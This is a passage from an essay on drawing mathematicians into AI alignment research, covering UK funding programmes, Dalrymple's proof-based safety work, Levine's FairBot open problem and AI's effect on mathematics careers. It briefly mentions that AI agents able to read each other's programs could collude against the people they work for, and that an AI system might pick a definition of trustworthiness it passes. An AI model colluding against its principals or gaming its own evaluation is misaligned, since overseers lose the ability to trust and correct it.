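The largest sums for theorists have come from the British government. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI announced grants to about 60 projects in eight countries. Not all of the projects are theoretical, but one grant for theory pays for a two-year research post in London, advertised as *Research Fellow*. The fellow will use applied mathematics and statistical physics to study how a network's depth affects what it learns, and whether this helps explain why safety training sometimes fails. It is too soon to expect results from the fund.

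Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a narrower programme based on mathematical proof. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which led to the programme, argued that ordinary testing will not be reliable enough for very capable systems, because they may find situations that no human tester has imagined. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods. Dalrymple proposed building a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, which people can inspect, and then proving that an AI system's actions have acceptable results in that model.

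Dalrymple accepted that verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, and aimed for certified solutions to particular tasks. Even then, the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world it relies on. Koblitz and Menezes made the same complaint about "provable security" in cryptography, and the world is much harder to model than an eavesdropper's powers. Nobody has yet certified a general-purpose AI system in this way.

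### Levine's open problems

In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine published *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to colleagues who know nothing about AI safety. Levine (2026) arranged the subject by branch of mathematics, so that a logician or a geometer can turn straight to a familiar part, and ended each part with at least one open problem. A public collection called MAIS contains many more problems.

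The chapter on logic concerns AI agents that can read each other's programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. FairBot is a program that plays this game by searching for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate, and it cooperates if it finds one. A group of logicians and AI researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

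1. *Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".* If a proof of this statement exists, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate.

2. *Arithmetic can prove this fact about the programs.* So there is a proof that if the statement is provable, it is true.

3. *Apply Löb's theorem.* This result of 1955 covers exactly such cases. If the axioms prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then they also prove the statement itself.

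4. *The proof therefore exists.* Both programs find it and cooperate.

FairBot also can't be cheated, as long as the axioms prove only true things about what programs do. But it may search forever, and a real program has a time limit. Levine's open problem is to determine how long a proof the two programs must search for. If the length grows slowly with the size of the programs, the theorem might describe something agents could do in practice.

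This problem is attractive and has an exact answer, but it is far from today's AI, because nobody can prove much about what a large language model will do by reading its parameters. Levine points out that agents that can read each other could collude against the people they work for. More than ten years ago, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group, also tried to attract mathematicians with problems of this kind. The FairBot theorem came out of that period, but the institute later mostly gave up on finishing its technical programme in time. Levine's collection should be judged by whether its answers get used, as well as by how many mathematicians it attracts.

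### When proofs are cheap

Levine's invitation appeared during an upheaval in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, days before the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. As Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Terence Tao told the congress that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". By October OpenAI had released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

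Early-career mathematicians have the most to lose. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Of these, 69.9% said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The survey was distributed through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be well below 70%. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, so the share may have risen since.

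A generation of mathematicians may now be looking for another field, as the physiologist Wundt was in the case Ben-David and Collins described. The survey does not show how many would choose alignment. One respondent was considering it, but would move only if they became worried enough about the risk and believed that moving would make a difference. Another thought it might be necessary to study "something more applied".

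More theorists may therefore be available just as proofs, one of their main products, lose value. Their definitions and taste may still be useful. In a protest that Tao introduced, Fields medallists describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. With today's models, Crick and colleagues could have obtained the theorem about comma-free codes within minutes, but the genetic code they proposed would still have been wrong. Levine gives a modern version of the mistake, in which an AI system produces a correct, computer-checked proof of something weaker than the mathematician meant. When proofs are easy to produce, it matters more to state the right thing. It is also easier to try out definitions, because a theorist can quickly learn what follows from each.

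The other answer is that AI will soon supply the definitions too. AI already supplies open problems. While Levine was writing, Claude and GPT models generated more than 100 pages of them in eight research areas, which became the MAIS collection. The Alignment Research Center is inviting expressions of interest from engineers who would automate its research.

There is some reason to expect models to get good at proving theorems before they get good at writing definitions. Developers can train a model on proofs by rewarding it whenever a computer accepts one, but no computer can check whether a definition of privacy or honesty is good. Researchers find out over years, by seeing whether other people use the definition and whether attackers get round it. The delay may be short, since models have improved at plenty of tasks that computers can't check. One test would be to train a model only on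 writing from before 1982 and ask it to define secure encryption.

In alignment, people also can't simply accept an AI system's definition of trustworthiness before they know whether they can trust the system, because it might choose a definition that it passes. Somebody has to judge the definition, and a theorist might do this well. But perhaps a few hundred such people would be enough, and mathematicians who have mainly solved problems set by others would not necessarily be among them.

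The supply of judges could also shrink. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues started out doing simple, tedious calculations for an older student, and gained a mentor. An AI model could now do those calculations. If taste comes from years of working on small problems, a field that leaves those problems to AI may produce fewer people with it.

### Recruits who end up advancing AI

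A mathematician who becomes interested in AI may take a job making it more powerful. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who argues that his colleagues have unusual influence over the danger because universities are a main source of talent for AI companies and many unsolved safety problems are mathematical. Because that talent can also make AI more dangerous, some mathematicians who worry about AI think it is more urgent to reach colleagues who are about to join a company, and may never have thought about human extinction, than to find them a research problem.

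The effect of recruitment depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. Suppose a programme attracts 100 theorists and 20 of them end up making AI more capable. If all 100 would have stayed in pure mathematics, the programme has added 20 people to capabilities work, but if 40 would have gone into that work anyway, it has reduced the number by 20. The changes of 2026 have probably made the second situation more common, which strengthens the case for recruiting.

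Some research advances both safety and capabilities, whoever does it. For example, a good theory of what networks learn would help people detect dangerous goals and train better models. Theorists can reduce this problem by choosing questions that companies have little commercial reason to answer, but they can't avoid it altogether.

The choice of employer matters too. Companies give researchers access but not control, as Aaronson found. Wentworth suspects bias in whom they select, and uses a thought experiment to illustrate the real incentive behind it. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly, but also needs a safety strategy, will tend to favour the safety researcher whose views allow that work to continue.

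Universities protect researchers who reach unwelcome conclusions, but they have few posts and no access to private models. New institutes can create posts and choose their own problems, though a small one may have nobody who can tell its members when they are wasting their time. The best place for a theorist depends largely on the research. Theorists can study FairBot or random networks without a company's private information, and developers have published the parameters of many trained models. But someone who wants to know how a particular frontier model acquired a goal probably has to work for its developer or have an agreement with it.

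### Conditions for recruiting theorists

The case for giving newcomers a shared model system rests on analogy. Laboratories could compare results because they worked on the same seven phages, as Delbrück had urged, whereas nobody could observe Rashevsky's ideal cell. The random networks in ARC's contest could serve as shared systems for alignment, and so could small trained language models, which have learned structure for researchers to find. A field should probably agree on more than one kind of system, because Delbrück's seven phages all killed their hosts, which made it easier for him to keep disbelieving in dormant viruses.

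There is better evidence that newcomers need time to learn. The pivot penalty applies to the first papers after a move, and Xiang and colleagues found that PhD students who had changed subject graduated more slowly. It is less clear that courses help. Utilistrutil and colleagues found that 68% of the MATS alumni they studied had published alignment research, and 78% of those gave the programme at least part of the credit. But MATS selects promising people, and the study had no comparison group of similar people who did not take part. The phage course had many distinguished graduates, but that evidence has the same weakness.

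The histories strongly support pairing a newcomer with a collaborator already in the field. May had Hassell, Delbrück had Ellis and then Luria, and Rashevsky never found an equivalent, although Osterhout had asked for one as a condition of his grant. The statistics are less encouraging, because Hill and colleagues found a pivot penalty in teams both with and without new collaborators. Their data can't distinguish collaborators who guided the newcomer from those who were only listed as authors, so this condition also rests mainly on analogy. For a theorist in alignment, the obvious partner is someone who trains and tests models, preferably someone who works nearby.

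Funding should last for several years, but most current offers are short. ARC's visits last about ten weeks, and the London post lasts two years. A theorist whose grant ends after two years has to apply for the next one using the very papers that the pivot penalty affects. The émigré chemists had their largest effect on American patents after about twenty years, even though they hardly had to learn a new subject. But long funding was not enough for Rashevsky, whom the Rockefeller Foundation supported on and off from 1934 until the early 1950s. One untested option is for a funder to promise five years and renew the grant only if someone outside the theorist's own circle has used the work.

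The money should also pay for new posts, or the field may gain famous names without gaining much research. The evidence for this comes from what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet émigrés arrived.

If AI advances as quickly as Tsimerman's forecast for mathematics suggests, twenty years is far too long to wait. Robert May is a more useful precedent, because he published his stability result within a few years of first reading about ecology. He found a belief that ecologists could state clearly, had the mathematics to test it, and took the answer to people who worked with real insects.
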